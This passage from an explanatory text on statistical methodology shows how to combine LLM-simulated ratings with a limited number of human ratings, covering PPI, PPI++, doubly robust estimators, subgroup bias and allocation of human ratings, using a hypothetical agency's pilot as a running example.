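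For yes-or-no ratings, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contrasts PPI with methods that model the simulated rater's mistakes. Suppose simulated raters flag 35% of all answers as unclear. In the human sample, they flag 70% of the answers that people find unclear and 20% of the others. If these rates hold for all answers, the true share *p* of unclear answers satisfies 0.7*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.35, so it is 30%. PPI estimates *p* without modelling the two kinds of mistake.

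### When the correction adds noise

If simulated ratings vary a lot but correlate only weakly with human ones, subtracting them makes the estimate less precise. With the same standard deviations but a correlation of only 0.2, the corrected estimate from the agency's 200 human ratings would be about as precise as an uncorrected estimate from 177.

A tuned version, PPI++, avoids this by multiplying the simulated ratings by a weight λ:

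mean human rating + λ × (simulated mean in the large set − simulated mean in the small sample)

A λ of 1 gives the original method, and a λ of 0 ignores the simulation. The variance is lowest when

λ = Cov(*Y*, *f*) / ((1 + *n*/*N*) σ_f²)

The agency's standard deviations imply a covariance of 0.275 and a correlation of 0.46, so the best λ is 0.75. The estimate becomes 3.39, and the 200 ratings give about as much precision as 252 would without the simulated ratings.

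Krsteski and colleagues compared the untuned and tuned corrections on one question about diet and two about public opinion, using 100 human responses per question and four ways of generating the simulated answers. The untuned correction always lost precision, reducing the effective sample size by 14 to 73%. The tuned correction raised it by 1 to 14%. Its average λ was between 0.05 and 0.3 for each question, so its estimates relied mostly on the human responses.

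### The efficiency ceiling

Let *r* be the correlation between simulated and human ratings of the same cases. With the best λ and an unlimited number of simulated ratings, *n* human ratings are worth

*n* / (1 − *r*²)

| Correlation | Largest gain | What 200 human ratings are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 208 |
| 0.3 | 10% | 220 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 267 |
| 0.7 | 96% | 392 |
| 0.9 | 426% | 1,053 |

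In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, Chen, Guo and Li (2026) show that this is a limit on what the predictions can contribute to estimating a mean, not a weakness of one method. (If the relationship between simulated and human ratings is curved, a method that fits the curve can do somewhat better than a single λ.)

The digital twins described earlier reached a correlation of about 0.2, which allows a gain of 4%. Disagreement among people also limits the gain. If two people's ratings of the same answers correlate at 0.07, even a program that predicted every answer's true average rating exactly, with no information about individual raters, could provide a gain of at most about 8%.

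Wei and Zhu measured the gains for 83 questions from two large American surveys, one on social attitudes and one on health. They used census data on more than three million people as the large set. Conventional prediction methods trained on survey answers raised the effective sample size by 7 to 12% on average, while the best language models raised it by less than 3%.

Results were much better for some questions. For self-rated health, which is closely related to age and income, the best conventional predictions added about a third. Language models can still be useful for new questions. GPT-5-mini's predictions of self-rated health correlated with real answers at 0.44, about as well as those of a conventional method trained on nearly 1,000 responses.

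Whether such gains are worthwhile depends on prices. At the 2023 prices in the AlpacaFarm study, the agency's 10,000 simulated ratings would cost $60, while 45 more ratings from crowdworkers would cost about $14, so asking more people would be cheaper. But if recruiting each applicant cost $20, those 45 ratings would cost $900.

To compare two designs, the agency can ask each applicant to rate an answer from both and apply the correction to the difference. Chen, Guo and Li show that *r* then becomes the correlation between the human and simulated differences, which may be much higher or lower than the correlation for single ratings. For example, a simulation might identify clear answers well but fail to predict which applicants prefer the cautious design.

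Even with a good correlation, a small human sample would not answer the agency's original question. Suppose A leads by 0.03 points and the differences have a standard deviation of 1. To have an 80% chance of detecting this lead at the usual 5% significance level, the agency would need about 8,700 applicants without simulation and about 6,500 with simulation at a correlation of 0.5.

### One correction can make a group's estimate worse

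A single correction moves every group by the same amount. Suppose simulated ratings are 0.8 points too high for older applicants and exactly right for younger ones. If the groups are equally large, the agency would subtract 0.4 from both. The overall mean would be right, but older applicants' ratings would still be 0.4 too high and younger applicants' would now be 0.4 too low.

Krsteski and colleagues saw this in the dietary survey. One overall correction reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but increased it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. It also reduced the error for the other five groups they examined, which were defined by ethnicity or income.

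If the agency wants to report results by age, it should calculate each age group's correction from that group's own human ratings. This is less precise. With the standard deviations used above, each group's estimate has a standard error of about 0.09 if the group has 100 human ratings and about 0.28 if it has ten.

### When the raters differ from the target population

So far, the 200 raters have been a random sample of applicants. Suppose the agency instead uses an online panel in which 80% of people are under 50. Simulated ratings are 0.3 points too high for younger people and 0.8 too high for older people. The average difference in the panel is 0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × (−0.8), or −0.40, so the agency again gets 3.40.

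But half of its applicants are 50 or over, so the average difference should be −0.55 and the estimate should be 3.25. The 95% confidence interval, about 3.27 to 3.53, excludes the correct value.

Skipped ratings cause a similar problem. People may decline to rate answers about a frightening diagnosis, or give up halfway through a long questionnaire. If the remaining ratings come mostly from people who found the answers easy to read, the measured difference will not represent everyone.

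Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, address both problems with the estimator

(1/*N*ₜ) Σ μ(*W*, *f*) + (1/*N*ₛ) Σ α × (*Y* − μ(*W*, *f*))

The first sum runs over *N*ₜ cases from the target population, which need no human ratings. The second runs over the source population, the *N*ₛ cases that the agency gave to its available raters.

- *W* contains the rater's recorded traits and the content of the answer, and *f* is the rating from a language model with a matching persona.
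- μ is a model that predicts the human rating from *W* and *f*. It learns from the available human ratings how much weight to give the persona's rating, so the two need not be close. The first sum averages its predictions for the target population.
- *Y* − μ is the error of that prediction in a case with a human rating.
- α is a weight that makes the available cases represent the target population. It is zero if the rater skipped the case. Otherwise it is the case's frequency in the target population relative to the source population, divided by the probability that the rater would complete it.

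In the agency's panel, an older person's rating gets a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and a younger person's gets 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The weighted average difference is then −0.55, the correct value. If older people complete only half of the ratings they are asked for on medical questions, the weight of each completed rating doubles to 5.

### Two routes to a valid estimate

The method is *doubly robust* because the estimate can be right if either μ or α is right. If μ predicts the average rating correctly for every kind of case, its errors average to zero whatever the weights are. If α is correct, the weighted errors measure how far off the predictions are in the target population, and adding them removes the bias.

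When the estimated completion rate and μ are both slightly wrong, the bias depends on the product of the two errors. Suppose one group of applicants completes 40% of ratings but the agency estimates 50%. The group's weights are then a fifth too small. If μ is also half a point too high for the group, the group's estimate will be too high by 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1 points.

Getting only one part right is not enough for a valid confidence interval. Guerdan and colleagues require the product of the two errors to shrink faster than 1/√*N*ₜ as the sample grows, which can happen even if each error shrinks fairly slowly.

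The method also assumes that people with the same recorded traits would rate the same answer alike, on average, in both populations. A panel member who rates chatbots for extra money may have the same age, sex and education as an applicant whose last claim was refused. If the refusal makes the applicant want more cautious answers, weighting by those traits cannot correct the difference. The agency would need to record experience with claims in both groups.

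### Tests on PRISM and DICES

Guerdan and colleagues tested the estimator on conversations from PRISM and DICES. In the PRISM test, the available ratings came from conversations on controversial subjects, while the target was conversations on any subject. In the DICES test, the available conversations each contained one type of harm, while the target conversations contained several. They also varied the raters' demographics, the share of missing ratings and the quality of the persona ratings. The table shows how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true mean, averaged over these conditions.

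| Method | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|
| Persona ratings only | 0% | 0% |
| Available human ratings only | 0% | 0% |
| PPI++ | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI, a more flexible version of PPI | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, with two separate models for the weight | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, with the weight estimated directly | 93% | 86% |

The last two rows differ because α is a ratio, and when the cases involve text, small errors in its numerator or denominator can produce huge weights. Estimating the ratio directly was more stable.

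PPI++ had a small average error on PRISM, about one point on a 100-point scale, but its intervals were only about one point wide and were centred in the wrong place. The best doubly robust version had an average error of about half a point and wider intervals. On DICES, the doubly robust version's intervals still missed the true value 14% of the time, nearly three times as often as they should.

The PRISM test provides little evidence about how well personas represent people, because GPT-5 generated the "human" ratings. The DICES test used real human ratings, and a further comparison on DICES replaced the artificial ratings with persona ratings from four language models. GPT-5's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.43 and GPT-4o mini's at 0.23, and the more closely correlated ratings gave more reliable intervals.

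### Checking whether a correction is possible

*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) proposes three checks for simulated consumer panels. For each group, the results determine whether to trust the simulated answers, correct them or abandon them.

| Check | Data required | Adequate | Reason to walk away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective share of the simulated panel left after weighting it to match the target population | The target population's traits | Above 10% | Below 1% |
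| Rank correlation between different models' estimates for the groups | A second language model | Above 0.80 | Below 0.50 |
| Slope of human ratings against simulated ones within each group | Human ratings | 0.5 to 1.5 | A reversed sign |

The first two checks take little effort, but passing them is never enough to trust a simulation. In one example, three models put Democrats, independents and Republicans in the same order by how warmly they felt towards the Democratic Party, but the average ratings from simulated Democrats were 55, 84 and 90 on a 100-point scale, compared with 73 from real Democrats.

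The third check also has a gap, because the slope is still 1 if every simulated rating is exactly two points too high. The agency should compare the averages as well. A good slope on one task may not carry over to another. For one set of digital twins, the slopes were 0.80 to 0.93 for grocery purchases but 0.25 to 0.28 for a well-known reasoning error.

Tigre and Souto's correction for people who did not respond requires a list of everyone invited, showing each person's traits, simulated ratings and whether they answered. A team that has only the completed questionnaires can't estimate how likely each kind of person was to respond. The agency should therefore keep a record of every applicant it invites to the pilot, including those who ignore the invitation.

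The list is not enough if people's willingness to respond depends on the rating they would have given. Tigre and Souto showed this by hiding some of the real answers in an American election survey. When the chance of hiding an answer depended only on recorded information, a doubly robust estimate was off by less than 0.03 points on a 100-point scale, and about 95% of the intervals contained the true mean. When the chance depended on the answer itself, the estimate was off by 5 to 6 points and almost none of the intervals did.

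For example, if applicants who dislike design B close the page without rating it, the remaining ratings will be too high, and weighting by age and education may not fix this. The agency could reduce the problem by asking for the rating immediately after the answer and following up with some of the applicants who left.

Teams should also compare every corrected estimate with the human ratings alone. Tigre and Souto found that, in an earlier version of their method, the terms meant to correct the simulation cancelled out exactly. Its estimates had looked accurate because they were essentially the average of the human ratings.

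### Dividing the human ratings among groups

The best way to divide a limited number of human ratings depends on what the agency wants to estimate. Suppose it can afford 200 ratings, and the differences between human and simulated ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 among older applicants and 0.6 among younger ones. If the agency corrects each group separately and ignores the small uncertainty from the simulated ratings, the standard errors are as follows.

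| Ratings from older and younger applicants | Overall | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 0.067 | 0.120 | 0.060 |
| 133 and 67 | 0.064 | 0.104 | 0.073 |
| 160 and 40 | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

The second row is best for estimating the overall mean. It follows the rule that a group's share of the ratings should be proportional to its population share multiplied by the standard deviation of its differences. The third row gives equally precise estimates for both groups.

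The number of human ratings needed depends on how much the simulation's errors vary, not how large they are. If every simulated older applicant were exactly two points too generous, a few human ratings would be enough to show the error. If half were four points too generous and half were accurate, the agency would need many more to estimate the same average error.

A team usually doesn't know these standard deviations in advance. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore start with a random sample of human ratings and train a program to predict the language model's squared error from the rater's demographics. They then collect more ratings in batches, favouring people for whom the predicted error is large, and update the program after each batch. To correct for overrepresenting these people, they weight each rating in the final estimate by the inverse of its chance of selection.

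They tested this with GPT-5.2 and 200 human ratings per task from POPQUORN. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| | Random sampling | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness, aged 50 or over | 13.6 | 11.2 |
| Politeness, average of three age groups | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| Offensiveness, aged 50 or over | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Offensiveness, average of three age groups | 3.9 | 6.0 |

Adaptive sampling improved the estimates for older raters, who were the hardest to simulate, but made the estimates worse on average across age groups. On offensiveness, the error for people aged 18 to 34 rose from 2.4 to 7.3 points. The allocation changed only slightly, with older people supplying an average of 12 politeness ratings instead of 9 and 26 offensiveness ratings instead of 22. The results come from only 20 repetitions, so some of the changes in error may be due to chance.

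The method doesn't necessarily collect more ratings from minorities. On offensiveness, Black participants supplied an average of 6.8 ratings instead of 9.0. In tests on artificial data, adaptive sampling beat random sampling only when people rated at least a fifth of the items, because the program needs enough ratings to estimate where the errors are. With a smaller budget, the agency would do better to set a minimum number of ratings for each group it wants to report on.

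### Groups with no human data

Simulated ratings can't be corrected for a group that has supplied no human ratings, because the correction is the average difference between the group's human and simulated ratings. Weighting doesn't help either, since the group has no human ratings to weight.

The agency could apply the correction for younger applicants to older ones, but it would be assuming that the simulation makes the same errors for both. A doubly robust estimator can also produce an estimate for older applicants by extending the pattern it found among younger ones, but the agency can't use the data to check that estimate.

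Without such an assumption, the agency knows only that older applicants' mean rating is between 1 and 5. With a corrected mean of 3.40 for younger applicants, the overall mean could be anywhere from 2.2 to 4.2. More simulated ratings cannot narrow this range, but even 20 ratings from randomly chosen older applicants would narrow it considerably.
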